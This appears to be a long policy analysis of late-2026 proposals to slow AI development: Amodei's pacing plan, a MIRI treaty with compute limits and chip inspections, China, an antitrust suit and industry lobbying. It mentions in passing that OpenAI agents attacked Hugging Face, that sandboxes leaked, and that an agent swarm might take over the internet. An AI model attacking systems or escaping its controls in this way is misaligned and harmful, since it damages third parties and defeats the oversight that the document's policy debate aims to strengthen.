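| *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, March 2023 | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | After at least six months |
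| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | When scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it |
| Draft treaty by MIRI researchers, November 2025 | Large training runs, and research that leads towards superintelligence | When the danger has passed, possibly after decades |

In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research. The request is modest, but the signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind. Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, added that the effort would work only if it was international, and that a bad version could make things worse.

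Amodei's September essay went further, with a plan in three steps. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. In November he set out five principles for a law covering frontier developers, which Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises:

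- Companies assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, as well as before release.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and regulators can block a release, a training run or internal use.
- Every frontier developer hosts embedded evaluators.
- A much more capable new model cannot help to build its successors for 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. A qualified agency can extend the wait.
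- Regulators block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

According to Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor because it would keep the loop of AI building AI from running out of control. He hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before models become critically capable. But Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by only 126 days, so the wait alone would not achieve that.

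The capability thresholds could slow development much more, but Amodei gives no values for them. He prefers them to caps on compute, which makes sense because two models trained with the same compute can have very different capabilities. But a compute cap is easier to enforce, because an inspector can work out the size of a training run before it begins, whereas nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it is at least partly trained.

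The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter attracted more than 30,000 signatures, but no leading developer paused. Musk signed it and founded xAI the same year. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because the models could not act as agents or deceive anyone in a serious way, so researchers would have had little to study. That is a fair point about experiments, but governments could have used the time to work out how to inspect data centres, which did not require a more advanced model. Three years later, the companies' own staff complained that the world still lacked the tools for such inspections.

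### "Infeasible and undesirable"

In November Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes it can be built safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that building AI safely was impossible.

The worry about authoritarian states applies to a pause they refuse to join. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi asks Amodei whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party took part. The benefits of AI are a good reason not to pause for decades, but a weaker reason not to pause for a year. A one-year pause would prevent more deaths than it caused if it reduced the risk of extinction by one percentage point.

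That leaves Amodei's belief that developers can build AI safely, and Zvi finds no explanation of why he holds it. Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, says the company does not yet have a plan for building superintelligence safely. Amodei told CBS that the probability of something bad happening is very low "if we build in the right way" and very high otherwise (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). If the risk depends so much on the method, one would want to know that developers had found the right one before they went much further.

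Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, offers another explanation for the industry's preference in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. Martin describes a "collective fatalism" among developers, who think that somebody will eventually invent whatever is possible. On that view, an indefinite pause looks impractical, and the most anyone can hope for is to slow development somewhat. But a two-year pause does not require preventing AGI forever.

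I think the best argument for pacing is that safety researchers would keep getting new models to study, with more time for each. It would also cost less, so companies and governments are more likely to agree to it. Its main drawback is that a company can call almost any speed "paced". Some AI safety experts said Amodei's proposals would not stop the most dangerous advances, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

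### Would China overtake the United States?

The most common objection to slowing down is that China wouldn't. How much this matters depends first on how far behind Chinese developers are. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei as saying that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead. ChinaTalk estimates the lead at six to seven months. Zvi thinks it is larger than Amodei suggests, particularly if China had to advance the frontier itself instead of following.

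Suppose American developers are nine months ahead and halve their speed, while Chinese developers carry on as before. The gap shrinks by half a month every month and closes after 18 months. In that time the Americans make nine months' progress instead of 18, which gives safety researchers nine extra months. If the Americans stop completely, China catches up after nine months, and safety researchers again gain nine months.

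A country that slows down alone can gain only as much time as its lead over its rivals, and it gives up that lead in the process. Amodei wants one to two years, but on his figures the United States could gain only six to 12 months this way. Kumari (2026) notes in *AI slow down* that Amodei recognises this limit on what democratic countries can do alone.

This calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because part of China's progress depends on America's. If American companies slowed down, Chinese developers would probably slow down somewhat too.

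Amodei also wants to lengthen the lead. He would restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, protect models better against theft, and stop unauthorised *distillation*, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs (The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). These measures could provide more time, but they also make it harder to persuade China to slow down, because Chinese officials have little reason to help if America will pace itself only as long as it stays ahead. The state-run newspaper Global Times called his essay a "Cold War playbook" (The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*, 2026).

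The objection also assumes that the first country to build superintelligence will benefit from it, which is true if that country can control the system. If neither country knows how to control superintelligence, losing the race is no worse than winning. A Chinese lead in controllable AI could still endanger other countries, so a government has to weigh that danger against the risk of losing control. The more likely loss of control is, the better an agreement with China looks compared with a race.

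### How a treaty would work

The most detailed plan for such an agreement is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares also work. Scher and his colleagues think that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They think that if both countries stopped but nobody else did, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. Their treaty would therefore have to cover the world, with the United States and China in charge.

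The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of the calculation. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times as much compute as the treaty would allow. People could keep using existing models, but companies could not train new ones at anything near the present scale.

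To enforce the limits, governments would have to find the world's AI chips. Intelligence agencies and police would trace existing chips through sales records, electricity use, informants and surprise inspections. New chips are easier to track because only a few companies can make them. Owners would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (a common Nvidia chip) into monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect many universities and small firms as well as the large AI companies.

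Inspectors at these facilities would check whether the chips were running existing models, which the treaty allows, or training new ones. At first they would need continuous physical access. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms built into the chips might do some of this checking.

Governments would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating harder to detect, with exceptions for specific applications such as self-driving cars. They would check compliance by interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers and gathering intelligence.

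A country that broke the treaty's rules or refused to join would face export controls and sanctions. If these failed, other countries could use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt its work. That wording could cover sabotage or even an air strike, like the one Israel carried out on an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. Enforcing a treaty this way could itself start a war, so the treaty is worth having only if the danger it prevents is very large.

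### Could a country cheat?

A country could probably hide a small training run but not a frontier one. An H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second when it uses low-precision arithmetic and runs at half its top speed. A secret site with 1,000 of them could reach the treaty's upper limit in 12 days. It would use roughly as much electricity as 1,000 American homes, so spies might easily miss it.

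A frontier training run is far larger. OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips for its biggest run. If that run kept 100,000 H100s busy for three months, the secret site would need 25 years to do the same work. A government that wanted to finish in a few months would have to hide enough power for a city, along with tens of thousands of chips that only a few factories can produce. Verification only has to catch violations large enough to matter, before the training is finished.

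*How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, October 2026) surveys the available methods and separates those a country can use by itself from those that need the other side's cooperation. The distinction is useful because a treaty would be more stable if each side could confirm the main facts without trusting the other. Satellites can find a large data centre whoever owns it, but they can't see what the chips inside are calculating, so inspectors would still have to go in.

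### The weakest step

The limits on research are the part of the treaty most likely to fail. Scher and colleagues would rather not restrict research, but they think compute limits would soon be useless without those limits. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability by about two thirds each year. The table shows what would happen if this trend continued while the compute limit stayed the same.

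| Years of further algorithmic progress | FLOP needed to match a 10²⁴ model of today | Time needed on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 80 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 days |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 1 day |

After six years, anyone with a $500,000 cluster could legally reach, in a day, the level of danger that the treaty now treats as the most acceptable. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the Transformer alone saved as much compute as about two years of ordinary improvement.

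Enforcing a ban on research is much harder than counting chips, because people can develop ideas without a factory or power station. Scher and colleagues are somewhat reassured that probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do this work, few enough for investigators to track. This was a reasonable argument in November 2025, but it is weaker now that AI does a growing share of AI research. Chips running an existing model would look legal to an inspector, even if the model was being used only to design better training methods.

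According to the draft, once AI can automate much of AI development, governments must control how people run models as well as how they train them, which would be more intrusive. Anthropic decided in November 2026 that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research. A treaty negotiated today would therefore need to set rules for what the most capable agents may work on and provide access to records of what they have done. That might be possible for models that run only in a few companies' data centres, but it would be close to impossible for models whose weights anyone can download, and China promotes open-source AI.

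So the objection about algorithms is strong against any plan that limits only compute for decades, but weaker against a pause of a year or two. On the figures above, two years of progress would reduce the compute needed by a factor of nine, and regulators could lower their limits to match.

### Would progress jump when a pause ended?

Some critics expect a pause to cause problems later. If chipmakers kept producing chips and researchers kept finding better methods during the pause, developers could use them all at once when it ended. This accumulated capacity is called *compute overhang*.

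Suppose again that compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple every year, so that developers normally take a ninefold step from one year's model to the next. If they paused training for two years while everything else continued as before, their first new model could be an 81-fold step from the last one, with no model in between. It would be no more powerful than the model they would otherwise have built by that date, but researchers would have missed the chance to find faults in an intermediate model, where those faults might have been less dangerous.

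Governments could prevent most of this by raising the limit in stages instead of removing it all at once. Companies would also have less reason to buy chips they weren't allowed to train with, though they would still want many to run existing models. The overhang is therefore mostly a problem for short, badly planned pauses.

A more serious version of this problem is that a country could leave the treaty early. Because Scher and colleagues would let people keep their chips, that country could quickly start training, before others could react. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might delay it by a decade or more, but the world would lose most of the AI it already uses. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips and rely on inspections and enforcement.

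### What would researchers do with the time?

When Amodei discussed the 2023 letter, he asked what anyone would do with a pause. He now answers that current models are an "almost endless gold mine" of information about how to build AI well and what can go wrong. During a pause, researchers could study how misaligned behaviour develops in training, work on *interpretability* (understanding what happens inside a model), and test each model for longer before anyone relied on it. Companies could also fix more ordinary problems, such as the leaky sandboxes at OpenAI.

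The extra time will be wasted if the same people spend it making models more capable. One way to prevent this is to move staff into safety work, as Anthropic has done. Another would be to end the pause only once companies had solved certain problems, which would make them much keener to solve those problems than a fixed end date would.

Scher and colleagues doubt that a short pause would be enough. They say a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but nobody knows how hard alignment is. They therefore want governments to prepare for a long halt and shorten it if things go well. Some developers hope to save time by having AI do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues reply that an AI capable enough to solve the problem may be too capable to trust.

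Amodei and Bostrom both think researchers learn most from models close to the dangerous ones, which favours waiting until such models exist before slowing down. Scher and colleagues answer that no method can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear, so developers who wait may go too far. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face supports both views. Researchers learned a great deal from the agents that carried it out, but OpenAI had not expected them to attack anyone.

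A long halt would also have diminishing returns. Ten years in, researchers would still be studying roughly the same models as in the first year, and methods that worked on those might fail on stronger ones. A short pause or a slower pace has clearer benefits, because there are known faults to fix and many models that nobody has properly studied. I think slowing down by a year or two would probably make AI safer if companies used the time for safety work and their rivals slowed down too.

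### Who would control the brakes?

Slowing AI development would give someone the power to block it. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, told his followers that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never discusses how to align the officials who would control it. He also thinks that regulating frontier developers would let today's leading companies write the rules and shut out newcomers.

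Amodei's rules would apply only to frontier companies, so a small start-up would not bear the cost until it caught up with them. But it might then face an expensive approval process that its established rivals had helped to design. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) makes a related complaint about Amodei himself. He agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but says that Anthropic is currently winning the race and should not set its pace. By November, Amodei had also said that self-regulation was not enough and that compliance should be compulsory, as it is for aircraft and medicines.

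The MIRI treaty would concentrate far more power than Amodei's law. Governments would track chips, monitor training and watch researchers, and an authoritarian government could abuse these powers. Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because if someone built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. They also note that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict some nuclear research.

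This reply works best if superintelligence is close. If it is decades away, people would live under the surveillance for all that time to guard against a distant threat. Having the surveillance expire unless governments renewed it, and giving rule-making and enforcement to separate bodies, would limit the damage in either case.

### The antitrust suit

Companies that want to slow down together may not be legally allowed to. On September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company) and Google. They want to represent paying subscribers across the United States. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, and that this will make subscriptions worth less.

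*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely mainly on the fact that Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed with Amodei on the day his essay appeared. They also cite the July staff statement, which acknowledged the pressure on each company not to slow down alone. The plaintiffs do not object to a company deciding by itself to slow down for safety.

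An essay and three approving replies are weak evidence of an agreement, and there is little sign that the companies carried one out. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, and said one of them ranked first on an independent index of coding agents.

The plaintiffs have a stronger argument when they say that competitors are not allowed to decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from a society of professional engineers, which had banned competitive bidding because it said low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. An actual agreement to slow AI down could therefore be illegal even if everyone involved had good motives.

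A careful company may legally slow down alone, but this gains little time and helps its rivals. An agreement between companies would gain more time but could break the law. Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". A law that set the same limits for everyone would solve the problem more completely, because companies would not need to make agreements with one another.

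### Where governments stand

President Trump at first rejected the warnings, writing on September 14 that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was a "HOAX" and part of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reported that he considers himself a sufficient guardrail. His AI adviser, David Sacks, told companies to "go ahead and pace the frontier" themselves and said China was very unlikely to join a global agreement. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said emergency legislation would make the United States lose the race to China (The Independent News' *Trump dismisses AI safety concerns as ‘hoax’*).

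Governments also have economic reasons to be cautious about slowing AI. Martin cites a projection that AI investment could reach 2.5 per cent of US GDP in 2027, and AI shares fell in the week after Amodei's essay. A government that slowed AI down sharply would risk causing a recession. It would certainly be blamed for the recession, and voters might never know if it had prevented a disaster.

China objected mainly to Amodei's plan to keep it behind. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance (The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026)). But he also called for all parties to work together. Ten days later, at the White House, President Xi Jinping said China and the United States had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control"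 (AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026)).

At that summit the two governments agreed to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents. They also established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of what Trump prefers to call "super intelligence", with the next exchange due by November, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*. Xinhua, China's state news agency, announced the same two measures in *Urgent* (2026). Neither side agreed to any limits on AI. Trump said before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that China did too.

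A hotline could still keep a government from mistaking an escaped swarm of agents for a deliberate attack. Scher and colleagues would begin with small steps like this, since their plan builds up to a treaty in stages. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963 and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests that August, after years of negotiation. They did not agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972.

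Democrats will control both houses of the new US Congress, which meets in January 2027. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders already have a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently, which goes further than the October 2025 statement. Public opinion favours slowing development in some way. In an early October Associated Press-NORC poll cited by josefely, 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent said too slowly.

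Any bill would still need Trump's signature, or two thirds of both houses to override his veto. If Amodei was right in September that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months, the new Congress has two to eight months to act.

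## Have AI companies lobbied against pauses and limits?

AI companies have rarely lobbied against a pause, mostly because legislators have seldom proposed one. They have mainly lobbied over safety rules, and above all over whether states may set them.

Critics often fail to distinguish four activities. A company can oppose a pause and still want strict testing, as Anthropic does. It can oppose a particular safety bill because it thinks the drafting is bad. It can ask Congress to override state laws, which weakens regulation only if the federal replacement is weaker or missing. California, for example, gives large developers 15 days to report a serious safety incident. Overriding that rule without replacing it would remove the duty to report, while replacing it with a three-day federal deadline would make regulation stricter. Finally, a company's executives and investors can fund candidates,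 sometimes for reasons that have little to do with AI.

### Positions on the main laws

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, who can show compliance by signing a voluntary code of practice. California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, and allowed the state to sue those that didn't. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar.

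The table draws mainly on the companies' letters, public statements and submissions to government. Meta's position on federal override comes from Financial Times reporting. A dash means the company took no prominent position of its own, though trade groups representing some of these companies lobbied against both California bills.

| Company | EU AI Act | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Federal override of state laws |
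|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Argued against classing general models as high-risk (paper, September 2022); backed the code (July 2025) | Opposed (letter, August 2024) | Asked that following federal or EU rules count as compliance (letter, August 2025) | Supported the amended version (December 2025) | For (White House submission, March 2025) |
| Google | Signed the code with reservations (blog post, July 2025) | Opposed (letter, 2024) | — | — | For (White House submission, March 2025) |
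| Meta | Refused to sign the code (public post, July 2025) | Opposed (letter, 2024) | Called it a positive step after it passed (September 2025) | — | Lobbied for it (June 2025) |
| Anthropic | Backed the code (July 2025) | Sought changes, then said benefits probably outweighed costs (letters, July and August 2024) | Endorsed (September 2025) | Criticised parts (June 2025); supported the amended version (December 2025) | Against a ten-year ban on state rules (New York Times article, June 2025) |
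| xAI | Signed only the code's safety chapter (July 2025) | Musk in favour (post on X, August 2024) | — | — | — |
| Nvidia | — | — | — | — | For (Huang to reporters, December 2025) |
| Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm | — | Opposed (2024) | Criticised (September 2025) | Opposed, through a campaign group | For (policy proposal, December 2025) |

The companies accepted disclosure rules more readily than rules that could block a release or expose them to lawsuits. SB 1047 could have done both, and OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the RAISE Act after Hochul cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million and brought the text closer to California's law.

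OpenAI has changed its position the most. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate committee that the government should license the most powerful models. The company then opposed SB 1047, arguing that such rules were a federal matter. But in March 2025 it offered the federal government voluntary collaboration in return for regulatory relief, according to Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026). On September 9, 2026, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called for mandatory national safety rules and endorsed four pending California bills, according to Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About*. This came two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the change could be a response to either the evidence of danger or the bad publicity.

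Anthropic's record is better than its rivals', though less consistent than Amodei suggests. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says the company helped pass SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois law, SB 315. Anthropic did endorse SB 53. But when New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark complained that the act's definitions were too broad and that it could hurt smaller companies. In 2024 Anthropic had asked California to drop parts of SB 1047 that would have let the state act before any harm occurred, and it did not fully endorse the bill even after legislators made changes.

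Amodei says the dangers were too unclear in 2023 and 2024 for anyone to write good binding rules, so Anthropic pushed for transparency first. He now wants the government to be able to block a model that fails tests for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control or automated research. This position is coherent, but it also means Anthropic began to ask for strong rules only once it was one of the leading companies.

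There is less of a record of lobbying by Google and xAI. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that both companies, along with Microsoft, agreed to let the US Commerce Department review their models early. Musk supported SB 1047 even though it would probably have applied to xAI, and xAI signed only the EU code's chapter on catastrophic risks.

### What the companies spend on lobbying

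Meta spent $5.9 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, more than any other large technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). Nvidia spent $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, each a record for the company. *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter, but that Google and Meta lobby on many subjects besides AI.

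*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by POGO, a group that monitors the US government, puts the total for Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI at about $7.5 million, but the companies' own filings add up to only $5.79 million. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes the gap to Nvidia using a different accounting method from the other two. That makes the companies hard to compare, but it doesn't explain why the same three figures would add up to more, so the filings are the safer guide.

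Anthropic nearly tripled its lobbying spending in the first half of 2026, to $3.53 million, and OpenAI nearly doubled its own, to $2.22 million, according to Financial Times figures in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Nvidia spent only $640,000 in all of 2024.

These sums are weak evidence of what the companies wanted. Anthropic spends more on lobbying than OpenAI and has asked for stricter rules. Exame points out that a company that lists a bill in its filing doesn't have to disclose whether it supports or opposes each provision. OpenAI's filing covers oversight of AI safety, security tests for frontier models, copyright, and antitrust protection for companies that share information. A lobbyist could work for or against limits under any of those headings.

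Not all of the campaign spending in 2026 was against AI regulation, although Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

### Who won the midterms?

Two networks of *super PACs* fought over AI policy in 2026. These committees can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, as well as the founders of Andreessen Horowitz and other investors. It wants light federal rules that override state ones. Public First formed a few months later to oppose it and wants stricter rules.

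| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates who won | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |
| Best-known success | Helped to defeat Alex Bores, the architect of the RAISE Act, in a New York primary | Helped to elect Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53 |
| Best-known failure | Darline Graham lost a Senate race in heavily Republican South Carolina | Spent $15 million supporting Bores |

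The figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Leading the Future had a higher success rate mostly because of whom it backed. If a group supports 40 candidates who are certain to win and eight with even chances, it can expect 44 winners out of 48 without changing any votes. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that only 5 per cent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. The networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million on the Bores race.

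*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) counted the crypto and AI industries together and found that their side had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. The combined count is weaker evidence about AI than it appears, because the crypto industry's own super PAC spent $166 million. AI industry spending also did not always win a candidate's agreement. The AI-funded group Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, Florida's next governor, who then came out in favor of state AI rules.

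But a group that wants to prevent legislation doesn't need to win many elections. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can block one. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, made the same point about the 60 votes after the election.

OpenAI did not fund Leading the Future, but it cannot entirely separate itself from its president's politics. Its employees evidently saw a connection, since many of them objected so strongly after the Bores race that Brockman backed out of giving another $25 million. Personal donations are also a poor measure of views on AI. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $116 million, mainly to Republicans, and that Musk spent about $224 million on Republicans in Texas. Such donors also care about taxes, crypto and much else, and Musk gave to a party whose leaders oppose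 AI regulation even though he had supported SB 1047.

Anthropic has given millions of dollars to a nonprofit linked to Public First on condition that the group does not use the money for elections. The condition has less effect than it seems to, because if Anthropic pays for a group's policy work, other donors can put more of their money into campaigns. Amodei also gave the super PAC network $1 million himself.

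Meta set up its own campaign groups, and the New York Times reported in February 2026 that the company planned to spend $65 million on them. The groups support candidates for state office who favour the AI industry, so the congressional results above don't measure their success. The focus on state races suggests that Meta wants to influence AI regulation, because states have passed most of the AI rules that American companies face.

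### Zuckerberg and Huang against a slowdown

In September 2026, Altman, Musk and Hassabis backed Amodei's call to slow down, but Mark Zuckerberg did not. He wrote that each laboratory has the responsibility and the incentive to move at whatever pace safety requires. He argued that customers won't want agents that disobey them, and that a company whose models cause harm will face lawsuits. He added in a post that Meta had held back its Muse agent to make it safer, without waiting for its rivals to do the same (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*).

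Zuckerberg has a point about acting first, since a company that knows its model is unsafe can delay the release without a treaty. He also said that Meta uses independent evaluators and devotes most of its compute to serving users rather than to recursive self-improvement (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). If that is true, Meta is avoiding one of the most dangerous kinds of research.

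Liability is a weaker safeguard than he suggests. A company worth $1.5 trillion that risks causing a $15 trillion disaster can lose at most a tenth of the damage, so even a perfectly enforced law would leave it too willing to take the risk. Courts are also slow. *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development* (Thomas, 2026) reports that, weeks before his post, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims by US states that it designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. The settlement came years after the alleged harm began and would cost Meta less than four months' earnings, based on its profit of more than $60 billion the year before. Meta had also opposed SB 1047, which would have made it easier to hold developers accountable in court.

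Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang rejected both an industry-wide slowdown and new laws. In August he said that laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control. By mid-September he told CBS that the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 was zero, according to Dina (2026) in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*. The two statements are compatible, since Huang still thinks that a company with an unsafe product should stop and fix it. Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia CEO urges rapid AI development despite safety concerns* reports that he told CBS America should go "as fast as we can, irrespective of anybody else", but that companies should never ship products before they are ready.

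Huang sells chips to most of the companies he is advising to hurry, which is a reason to check his argument. It has the same gap as Zuckerberg's. Both men rely on companies to withhold bad products, and customers do punish bad products. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran mainly on a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to sell, so customers had no chance to reject it.

### Are the companies that ask for rules seeking protection?

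*Regulatory capture* happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Since at least October 2025, David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, has accused Anthropic of seeking this. That month, he said that Jack Clark was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025) disagreed in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judging from long experience of corporate spin that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it".

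Sacks repeated the charge in a September 2026 post, reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026). He wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic have a duopoly at the frontier and can slow down whenever they like. If they insist on their preferred regulations first, he added, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". National Review, also suspicious of early movers who ask for regulation, warned in an editorial that the government might entrench Amodei's and Altman's companies as "virtual utilities" (quoted in The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*). Some on the left share the worry. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) wants regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

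Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) explains that an audit costs about the same whatever the size of the company, while liability grows with the harm a product does. A $5 million annual audit would take half the revenue of a start-up earning $10 million, but only 0.05% of the revenue of a company earning $10 billion. A large company might therefore welcome audits and stay quiet about liability. The article notes that Amodei's September essay does not mention product liability.

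The argument is weaker against Amodei's rules, which would cover only frontier developers, because a start-up that can pay $500 million for a training run can afford a $5 million audit. The article names Meta as the competitor with the most to lose, but Meta could easily afford audits too. The argument is stronger when applied to Meta's open models, whose weights anyone can download. A regulator could delay or forbid their release, which would help companies that keep their weights private.

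The suspicion has some historical support. Malone News, a partisan newsletter, notes that the big Chicago meatpackers supported federal inspection in 1906, partly because it helped them sell meat in Europe. They fought mainly over who would pay for it, and the Treasury ended up paying. Smaller rivals then had to meet the federal requirements too. But people also wanted safer meat, so a rule can serve both the largest companies and the public.

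Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but objects to his plan because every part of it would benefit Anthropic. He focuses on the embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf responds that banks admit supervisors because the law requires it, and that regulators can impose large fines. He argues that an evaluator who works alongside Anthropic's staff, does similar work and earns a fifth as much will eventually apply for a job there. He expects the evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at its client Enron.

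The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* adds that METR, Amodei's example of a suitable evaluator, has received money from Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded that foundation, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. Those ties are a good reason for someone else to choose the evaluators. METR has still criticized Anthropic publicly, saying that the company's risk report understated how fast its research was accelerating. Karpf goes too far when he says that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself, because Amodei has asked for the government to have the power to block his own company's models.

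### What would tell concern from self-interest?

Either motive would lead Anthropic to ask for regulation, so its requests alone don't show which one explains them. Support for rules that burden Anthropic more than its rivals would be more informative. A power to block dangerous releases partly meets that test, since it would affect the most capable models first. Export controls on chips don't, because they mainly hurt Nvidia and Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Support for strict liability would be better evidence than support for either of these.

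Sacks told the companies to slow down without waiting for a law, which is a fair test of their sincerity. Anthropic did so in November by postponing its next big training run, and that is some evidence against his accusation. But the delay was short and Anthropic gave up little, so it is not strong evidence that the company is sincere.

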